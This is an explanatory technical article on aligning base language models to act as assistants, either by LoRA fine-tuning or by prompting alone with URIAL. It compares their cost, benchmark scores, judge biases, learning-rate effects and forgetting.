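# Aligning language models with LoRA fine-tuning or with prompts alone: cost and performance compared

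## What is being compared?

LoRA fine-tuning and in-context alignment are two inexpensive ways to turn a pre-trained language model into an assistant. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights on example answers. In-context alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead puts instructions and a few worked examples, written by a developer, before every request. LoRA costs something to set up but then runs on short prompts. In-context alignment costs almost nothing to set up, but its longer prompts make each request slightly more expensive. Whether the two produce equally good assistants depends partly on how researchers define "alignment" and score the answers.

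### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its weights, which number in the billions in current models, determine those probabilities. During pre-training, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. To produce text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

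This procedure does not specifically train a model to answer questions. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions from the same exam. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the untruthful and toxic outputs of its model GPT-3 partly to this mismatch between predicting internet text and doing what a user wants. In one example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It continued with similar requests about the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, began to explain that people went to the moon.

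Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list the usual failures of a base model: it repeats the question, invents further ones, adds surrounding context, or gives answers that people find incoherent or unhelpful. Making the model larger does not by itself fix this. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, also named Bush but stopped after two sentences.

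### Two ways to supply the missing behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which some papers call instruction fine-tuning, continues the training on pairs of a request and a good answer. Write $x$ for the request, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer and $\theta$ for the weights. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, then has the form that Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, gives:

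$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example answer, given the request and the part of the answer before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the tokens that the base model was unlikely to write have the most influence on training. The request is used only as context and adds no terms. Otherwise, this is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, on different text. Both full fine-tuning and LoRA use this loss. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while LoRA freezes the model and trains two small matrices beside each chosen weight matrix.

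Jiang points out that SFT is limited because it shows the model only good answers. Preference training adds a contrast between better and worse answers. People rank several answers to one request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ranking, and reinforcement learning then moves the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this sequence for InstructGPT, and Lambert credits it with much of the warmth and reliability that users now expect. A developer's instruct model, its own assistant version of a base model, has often gone through both SFT and preference training.

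With in-context learning (ICL), a model adapts to instructions or examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. ICL relies on the model's tendency to continue text in a likely way, which also causes the problem. If a prompt contains three requests, each followed by a clear answer, a clear answer is likely to follow a fourth request too.

Suppose a developer has an example from Lin and colleagues that pairs a request for common types of renewable energy with an answer naming solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal and biomass. A user then asks for an explanation of the moon landing suitable for a six-year-old. Under SFT, the developer has already computed the loss on the tokens of the energy answer, adjusted the weights slightly, repeated this for many other pairs and saved the result. The adjusted model receives the user's request with little added text, and the energy pair is not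 in the prompt.

Under ICL, the energy pair goes in the prompt. The prompt contains a query heading, the energy request, an answer heading and the energy answer, then the same query heading, the moon-landing request and an answer heading with nothing beneath it. The unaltered base model continues from there. The fixed part of the prompt is the prefix, and each example pair in it is a demonstration. The next user's request needs the same prefix again, which is why Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, treat the choice as one between spending on training and spending at every use.

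### What "alignment" means in these studies

Under the formal definition in Jiang, a model is aligned with a person if, whenever the person rates one output above another, the model does too. That leaves open which preferences count, and studies of prompting and fine-tuning use "aligned" to mean at least three different things.

One thing being compared is how well a model follows instructions, including details such as the output format. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models a multiple-choice question about central-bank bond purchases and told them to output only the answer. Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned model, gave option A. Its base model, LLaMA-13B, wrote a sentence about increasing the money supply, which was right in substance but ignored the instruction.

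Another is adopting a style that people like. The bare list of energy sources above is correct, but Lin and colleagues observe that people often do not prefer such answers. Their method, URIAL, uses a prefix with a set of rules and three demonstrations written in a friendlier style. With this prefix, the energy answer has a greeting, a numbered list with a line or two on each source, and a closing offer of further help.

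Refusing harmful requests is different again, because the good answer does not do what the user asked. URIAL's prefix also includes a demonstration of this, in which a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer declines and suggests seeking guidance. OpenAI warned in 2022 that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem.

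Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. But OpenAI found no significant improvement over GPT-3 on sexual or violent content, denigration of protected groups or encouragement of abuse (the rates were equally low for both). The published comparisons also vary in what they test. Zhao and colleagues test only instruction following and leave safety to other work, and Zheng and colleagues concede that their benchmark largely neglects safety, so a high score in either paper is no evidence about refusals.

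### How the scores come about

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers commonly use a strong language model as the judge. MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the first turn asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the mean of the 160 marks. Some papers also report the two turns separately, which is useful for judging prompts because a prefix made of one-turn demonstrations contains no example of a follow-up.

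The MT-Bench study compared GPT-4's marks with the judgements of 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. On first-turn answers, with ties left out, GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner in 85% of cases, and two humans did so in 81%. With ties included, the figures drop to 60% and 63%, where chance would give 33%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. A difference of several points on MT-Bench is therefore fairly reliable, but one of 0.1 or 0.2 deserves little weight.

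AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same instructions. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

The raw win rate rewards length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo itself to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. Told to give as much detail as possible, it reached 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

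$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta \text{len}}{\text{sd}}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the $\theta$ terms (unrelated to the $\theta$ above) are the general quality of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The middle term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ is how strongly each model responds to that difficulty. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers had been equally long. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same two orders. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people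 vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Small models score low on this scale. Alpaca-7B, an early fine-tuned model, gets 5.9%.

The judges have known biases besides length. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. MT-Bench's scores avoid this problem because the judge grades one model at a time, and AlpacaEval randomises the order. Zheng and colleagues also padded 23 answers by restating the items of a list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judged the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers, giving them a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, but the researchers thought they had too little data to confirm this.

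Formatting may be the larger problem with newer judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the notation for headings, lists and bold type. Four judges favored the markdown version by 40 to 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o by 10. Two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on a subset of 30 pairs. Soumik also found almost no position bias, but tested for it with pairs of identical answers, which the judges of 2023 already rated as ties. The test doesn't show whether position matters when answers differ slightly, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds both position and length bias in judges that read images as well as text.

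This matters because a model can pick up a style from very little data. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Some of the MT-Bench gain is surely real usefulness, given how poorly a base model answers, but nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it is style.

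### Three comparisons that look alike

Papers on this subject make three comparisons that readers easily run together.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted base model against the developer's instruct model | The base model | The method, the amount and quality of the data, and often a stage of preference training |
| Prompt against fine-tuning on the same examples | The base model and the examples | Whether the examples go into the prompt or into the weights |
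| LoRA against full fine-tuning | The base model, the examples and the loss | Which weights the training changes |

The claim that made URIAL well known belongs in the first row because Lin and colleagues compared prompted base models with Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat. A draw is impressive for the prompted model, since the instruct model has had far more data, but a loss is harder to interpret. The instruct model may win because changing weights works better than prompting, or because its developer had more and better examples, or rankings of answers that would not fit in a short prefix.

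Only the comparison in the second row distinguishes between those explanations. Zhao and colleagues make both comparisons in one paper, first with official instruct models and then with models they fine-tuned themselves on as few as 3 and as many as 4,000 examples from the same dataset as the demonstrations in their prompts. The two sets of results measure different things, so a summary that substitutes one for the other can make prompting look much better or much worse than it is.

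The cost argument depends on the third row, even though that row involves no prompting. LoRA is the inexpensive alternative to prompting, but many fine-tuning experiments update every weight. Their results apply to LoRA only to the extent that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the same data.

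## How does LoRA fine-tuning work, and how close does it come to full fine-tuning?

LoRA works about as well as full fine-tuning with the amount of data usually used to turn a model into an assistant, provided the developer picks a suitable learning rate and adapts the right layers. It falls behind when the training text runs to billions of tokens. LoRA also tends to preserve more of the model's earlier abilities, though the evidence for that is more mixed.

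### The two added matrices

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices. Each matrix $W$ takes a list of numbers $x$, which represents a token in its context, and turns it into another list, $Wx$. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and adds something to it. In the notation of Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the modified matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns. The product $BA$ therefore has the same shape as $W$. The number $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer sets before training.

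Suppose $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, the size of an attention matrix in Llama-2-7B, and the rank is 16. $A$ reduces the 4,096 numbers in $x$ to 16, and $B$ expands those 16 back to 4,096. The software multiplies the result by $\alpha/16$ and adds it to $Wx$. $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 that full fine-tuning would train. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives the general count for an $m$ by $n$ matrix at rank $r$ as $(m+n)r$ weights for LoRA and $mn$ for full fine-tuning. The totals for a whole model are still large. An adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256.

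Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model's first output is exactly that of the base model. $B$ changes first because the gradient for $A$, which determines how training adjusts it, has $B$ as a factor and is zero while $B$ is zero. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change. As $B$ grows, changes to $A$ have more effect and the adapter effectively learns faster, so short runs need a higher learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each adjustment. Thinking Machines Lab suggests about 15 times the rate for full fine-tuning in runs of under about 100 steps and 10 times in longer ones, but describes the evidence for the first figure as anecdotal.

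The rank limits what the correction can do. The adapter has no effect on any input $x$ for which $Ax = 0$. When $A$ has 16 rows, these inputs form a 4,080-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional input space, although training can change which subspace it is. A higher rank loosens this limit, but the number of added weights grows in proportion.

The factor $\alpha/r$ keeps updates comparable across ranks. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, each a column of $B$ times a row of $A$, and dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, so the expected size of the first update is the same at every rank. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the best learning rate changed by a factor of less than 2 between rank 4 and rank 512. Raising $\alpha$ has partly the same effect as raising the learning rate, because $\alpha$ scales the whole correction. But when $A$ and $B$ share one learning rate, as they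 usually do, raising it also makes $A$ move away from its starting values sooner, while raising $\alpha$ does not.

After training, the developer can compute $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and store the result in place of $W$. The merged model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. The developer can instead keep the adapter as a separate file, which lets one server hold many adapters for the same model.

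QLoRA combines LoRA with quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 4 instead of the usual 16. Training never changes the frozen weights, so the software can round them once at the start, while the adapter stays at higher precision. The 65 billion weights of the largest first-generation LLaMA take 130 GB at 16 bits and about 33 GB at 4 bits. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration that a single GPU with 48 GB of memory can fine-tune a model of that size.

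Studies disagree on whether QLoRA matches full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier ones. The first found that QLoRA matched full fine-tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights. The second trained Llama 2 models on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of instructions and conversations, and found QLoRA worse than full fine-tuning across tests of knowledge, mathematics, chat and code. The two studies used different training data and tests, so their disagreement may have little to do with QLoRA's rounding of the weights.

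### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published *LoRA Without Regret* in September 2025 to find out when LoRA learns as much from each example as full fine-tuning does. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and over part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. For every condition, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best, because the best rate for one method works poorly for the other. They compared loss rather than grading generated answers because loss gives less noisy curves.

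At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower ranks followed this curve at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. On the 1-billion-weight model, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, which the researchers think may be random variation. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit across 14 models).

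LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices get an adapter. Attention matrices move information between tokens, while MLP matrices, which hold most of a model's weights, process each token separately. The original 2021 LoRA paper adapted only two of the attention matrices, and many developers followed it. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters did clearly worse than MLP-only adapters, even with a similar number of weights. For example, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, though each had about 250 million weights. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further gain.

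LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when batches were large. A batch is the group of examples that training averages over before each adjustment. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap between the two methods was small at a batch size of 32 and shrank during training, but it widened with larger batches, and a higher rank did not close it. The researchers suspect that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than one matrix. This may matter little in practice, because both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches.

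A year later, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar comparison at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers. They used nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and 5,000 examples from each of four customer datasets. In all 72 matched comparisons, the loss of full fine-tuning was equal to LoRA's or lower, so calling the results "the same" slightly overstates LoRA's performance. But the differences were tiny, and LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over the model before fine-tuning. At fixed default settings, the average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. A gap of 0.003 changes the probability of a typical token by about 0.3%.

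Nobody using the assistant would notice that, but loss is an imperfect guide to what users do notice. O'Neill and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers. Among runs with the same model, dataset and method, those with lower loss usually got better grades. But when they trained for eight passes over the data, the loss on unseen examples rose by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, while the grades held steady or improved. LoRA's grades matched or beat those of full fine-tuning.

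The most direct evidence about assistants comes from Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B on Tülu-v2-mix using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on MT-Bench, MMLU and school mathematics problems, even at the lower ranks. The model is old and small, but training a base model on general chat data is the case that matters for a comparison with prompting.

### How much an adapter can hold

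Thinking Machines Lab attributes the effect of rank to the adapter's capacity. By its account, LoRA should keep up with full fine-tuning as long as the adapter can hold the information in the training data.

Earlier work on synthetic datasets found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight if they train for long enough. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to memorise it. Language-model datasets usually have a loss of about 0.69 nats (1 bit) per token.

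A set of 1,000 example answers of 600 tokens each contains 600,000 tokens, and so at most about 600,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, which can store about 6 million bits, ten times what the data could require. A rank-16 adapter can store nearly 90 million bits, enough for close to 150,000 answers of this length. LoRA should therefore have enough capacity for the few thousand examples used in studies that compare it with in-context alignment.

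A vendor's experiment gives the estimate some support. Baseten (2025) fine-tuned models to write clinical notes of about 1,000 tokens. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Those notes hold about 30 million bits. On a model like Llama-3.1-8B, rank 4 can store about 22 million bits and rank 8 about 44 million, so the estimate would also put the limit between ranks 4 and 8. A larger or smaller model would shift the limit, and the close match may be partly luck.

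Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that the estimate is crude in other ways. It probably overstates the capacity needed, because memorising every answer takes more capacity than learning what carries over to new requests. The figure of 2 bits per weight also describes how much a network can hold after very long training, not how quickly it learns. In the experiments, an adapter that was too small learned less efficiently, but its loss did not hit a floor.

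By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning should need very little capacity, because each attempt at a problem yields a single reward, which carries about 1 bit of information. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, yielding about 320,000 bits, and LoRA with rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training software, reports reproducing this result with the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3. The guide recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning, but its reproduction covers only reinforcement learning.

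### Code, mathematics and billions of tokens

Biderman and colleagues used harder material, training Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, they trained on question-and-answer pairs and, separately, on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, which they call continued pretraining. They compared LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 with full fine-tuning, set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

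LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning on raw text. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens. In mathematics, the best scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, were 29.3% for full fine-tuning and 20.3% for LoRA. The capacity argument implies this shortfall, and Thinking Machines Lab agrees that LoRA does worse on datasets of this size.

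The results on question-and-answer pairs depended on the subject and the rank:

| Method | Code (HumanEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8% | |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7% | 62.4% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8% | 63.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 49.7% | 64.2% |

LoRA at rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics but fell 8 points short on code, where only rank 256 matched it. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller for mathematics because problems written in English are closer to the base model's pretraining data than code is.

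The capacity argument does not easily explain the code result. The code dataset has 73 million tokens, or about 73 million bits. A rank-64 adapter on Llama-2-7B has roughly 160 million weights and can store about 320 million bits, more than four times what it should need. Either the estimate is badly off for code, or rank affects learning in some way other than by limiting storage.

Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weight matrices from the fully fine-tuned ones and counted how many independent directions it took to account for 90% of the difference. It took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, so full fine-tuning does not naturally produce the kind of low-rank change that LoRA makes. They point out that a low-rank change that works just as well might still exist, even if full fine-tuning never finds it. They also made the measurement only for continued pretraining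 on code, where LoRA did badly anyway.

O'Neill and colleagues saw little benefit from very high ranks on smaller datasets. With 5,000 examples, the loss improved up to rank 64 and then levelled off. It was at most 0.003 higher at rank 32, and 0.006 to 0.010 higher at rank 8. They did not retune the learning rate for each rank, which may explain part of even these small differences.

### How much of the gap comes from the settings

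The learning rate can easily decide the result of a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, as *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026) shows. The study trained two kinds of model with 400 million weights to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe: an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which reads from left to right as chat models do. It used conventional learning rates, with LoRA's set to 10 times the rate for full fine-tuning. Over 15 runs per condition, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 percentage points on the encoder and by about 2.7 on the decoder.

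Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder. Both did best at a quarter of the original rate, which had lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. When they repeated the main comparison at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which they count as equivalent under a 2-point margin set in advance. Full fine-tuning's whole lead on the encoder had come from the learning rate. They did not repeat the search on the decoder, so it is unclear whether the gap there has the same cause.

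The ratio of 10 was right even in this case. What went wrong was that both rates were too high, and LoRA is more sensitive to that. The original rates followed Biderman and colleagues, who multiplied $BA$ by 2. Alderete and colleagues divided $\alpha$ by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself, which made their multiplier 16, and this may be why a rate that had worked elsewhere was too high for their adapters. Learning rates from different papers are hard to compare for this reason:

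| Study | Models | Multiplier on $BA$ | LoRA's learning rate relative to full fine-tuning's | Lead of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Llama 3 and Qwen3 | 32 divided by the rank | 10 times | None until the adapter is too small for the data |
| Biderman and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 2 | About 10 times | Large on raw text, and on code at ranks 16 and 64; none on chat data |
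| O'Neill and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama, 0.6 to 32 billion weights | 0.5 | About 33 times | About 2% of the improvement in loss |
| Alderete and colleagues | 400 million weights | 16 | 10 times | 2 to 3 points, and none on the encoder after tuning |

The ratio of 33 probably conflicts little with the ratio of 10, because O'Neill and colleagues tried rates about a factor of 3 apart, so the two ratios are only one step apart. The findings on $\alpha$ do conflict. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues found that an $\alpha$ of 512 did much better than 32 at every learning rate they tried, while Thinking Machines Lab used 32 at all ranks and could not improve on it.

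Differences in tuning also explain some of the advantages claimed for improved versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tested ten LoRA methods on commonsense questions with the small model Gemma-3-1B. When each method used its own best learning rate, all ten scored about 37%. One needed a rate less than a tenth of plain LoRA's, so testing both at the same rate would have made one of them look worse than it is.

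LoRA's accuracy also depends on the form of the training answers. When Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, LoRA's accuracy rose by 4 points to 82.7%, about the same as full fine-tuning (82.6%), with no change in the learning rate. A sentence of the same length with no relevant content did not help. An assistant's training answers are full paragraphs, so a deficit seen with single-word answers may not apply to them.

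The learning rate, the choice of layers and the rank explain most of the reported gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning on instruction data. They don't explain the gap on billions of tokens of raw text, where Biderman and colleagues tuned the learning rate and still found that LoRA at rank 256 trailed full fine-tuning. They also don't remove LoRA's penalty for large batches or the remaining 2% gap in O'Neill and colleagues' losses.

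### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. After training on code questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model 50.9%. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly the same, at 55.9% for full fine-tuning and 56.7% for rank-256 LoRA.

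A model that has changed less will naturally forget less, so LoRA and full fine-tuning should be compared on how much they forget for the same amount learned. On code, a model trained with LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and kept more of its earlier ability. On mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and also found less forgetting with LoRA. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

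In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that LoRA is "just as prone to overwriting knowledge" as full fine-tuning. They argue that merging an adapter can change every entry of the weight matrix. This is true, but it doesn't establish their claim, because a rank-32 correction can change every entry and still affect the output through only 32 directions of the input. They also didn't run full fine-tuning for comparison.

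Their experiments do show that LoRA can seriously damage a model's general abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 instruct models on 1,000 examples of a single narrow task, such as writing headlines or simplifying text, and tested them on six general benchmarks before and after. The average benchmark score fell by 15.4 points, while performance on the trained task rose by only 2.5. Larger models lost more. The 14-billion-weight model dropped by 20.9 points, to below the 1.5-billion-weight model's starting score.

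Some of this drop may come from a change in how the models answer rather than from lost knowledge. Two of the six benchmarks grade text that the model writes, and a model trained to answer everything with a headline will fail them even if it retains the knowledge they test. A fall of 60 points on each of those two would lower the six-test average by 20. These were also instruct models trained on one task, not base models trained on varied conversations. When Biderman and colleagues trained on Tülu-v2-mix for six passes, LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

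O'Neill and colleagues make the comparison missing from the replay paper, at least for instruction following. They tested their models on IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions about things like length and format. Scores fell after training on a customer's task and often fell further with more passes over the data. In one steep case, the score of Qwen3-8B, fully fine-tuned on customer-support data, dropped from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. Scores fell about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. So the claim that both methods do equal damage looks right for instruction following after narrow training, but wrong for the knowledge and commonsense tests, where LoRA usually does better.

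Developers can cheaply reduce the loss of earlier abilities whichever method they use. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), penalising changes to the weights that matter most for those abilities recovers about 4 points. Riemer and colleagues instead penalise changes in the model's output probabilities and mix ordinary web text into the training data. With a light penalty and one passage of web text per example, the average loss on the general benchmarks fell from 15.4 points to 2.8, and the models learned the new task just as well.

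## How can a prompt alone make a base model behave like an assistant?

URIAL gives a base model about 1,000 tokens of rules and examples, which make a friendly, well-organised answer the most likely continuation. The usual explanation is that the model acquired its knowledge and skills in pre-training, so a short prompt is enough to bring them out. The evidence supports this well for style and format, but less well for skills like mathematics, where task-specific training helps a lot.

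### Templates, plain demonstrations and retrieved ones

Lin and colleagues released URIAL in December 2023 and compared it with three simpler prompts on Llama-2-7B. The simplest has no examples, only the query and answer headings, with the user's request between triple backticks (the marks programmers put around a block of code) and an opening set of backticks for the answer. Text laid out like this usually has an answer in the second block. The software can stop generating as soon as the model closes that block.

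The next prompt adds a few demonstrations in the same layout, with answers in the plain style of ordinary instruction datasets. One of these answers is the bare list of five energy sources.

Retrieval replaces the fixed demonstrations with ones chosen for each request. Lin and colleagues collected 800,000 request-and-answer pairs from public datasets and used a small model to turn each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each new request, the software found the three pairs whose requests were closest in meaning and put them in the prompt. If a user asked for a bread recipe, the prompt might include three other baking questions and their answers.

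To compare the prompts, Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 instructions from existing tests. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The other 200 instructions were harmful or provocative, and ChatGPT scored the answers to them for safety.

| Prompt for Llama-2-7B | Average of the six marks | Depth | Safety | Words per answer |
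|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare template | 2.90 | 2.69 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Plain demonstrations | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Retrieved demonstrations | 3.72 | 3.62 | 2.17 | 157 |

Plain demonstrations made the answers clearer and more accurate but cut their length almost in half. The model apparently copied the examples' short length as well as their layout, which would explain why depth did not improve.

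Retrieval did much better, but the relevance of its examples may not be the reason. Lin and colleagues chose pairs with longer answers for the retrieval collection, so the retrieved examples differed from the plain ones in length as well as topic. Retrieval also makes each request slower, because a server can reuse its stored work on a fixed prefix but must process a new prefix from the start.

None of these prompts made the model reliably refuse harmful requests. URIAL did much better on safety and raised the average score to 4.33, using the same three demonstrations for every request. Those demonstrations are usually unrelated to the user's topic, so they must help the model in some way other than by giving it information about that topic.

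### What is in URIAL's prefix

The prefix has 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. It begins with rules that Lin and colleagues adapted from the system prompt of Llama-2-chat, the standing instructions that the developer recommends for that model. The opening lines describe the document as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with queries under one heading and answers under another. For a base model, these lines work more like the introduction to a web page than the instruction an instruct model would take them to be, and they make more conversations of the same kind likely to follow.

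The remaining rules describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, with answers that are well structured, detailed and engaging. It must not write anything false, harmful or illegal, even if that might help the user, and it may decline controversial topics.

Three demonstrations follow. Two are the requests about torturing a friend and about renewable energy. In the other, a user playing a detective asks how to get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the answer gives six lawful techniques, such as building rapport and presenting evidence.

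Lin and colleagues wrote the answers to follow a pattern they took partly from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each answer opens with a greeting and a sentence that addresses the user's question. In the answer about energy, that sentence introduces a list of common energy sources. Besides being polite, this opening steers the model toward answering, because a list of energy sources is then far more likely to follow than another question or a change of subject.

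The two answers that give information then continue with a numbered list, in which every item has a short topic, a colon and some details. Lin and colleagues chose this format to draw information out of the base model efficiently. It might work because once the model has written "Geothermal Energy" and a colon, the most likely next words are facts about geothermal energy. Lin and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT and similar models often answer in lists, presumably because they were rewarded for doing so when trained on human feedback.

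How each answer closes depends on the topic. The energy answer sums up and invites further questions. The detective answer ends with a legal warning and an offer of more help, and the refusal with a warning that violence has serious consequences for both people. Lin and colleagues deliberately introduced these warnings with words such as "Remember", because instruct models use such words often and base models are less likely to.

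They also made the refusal longer than a bare apology by adding sympathy and practical alternatives, such as reporting the theft. The detective example in the prefix may usefully balance this refusal, because it gives a helpful answer to a sensitive question that mentions interrogation and confession.

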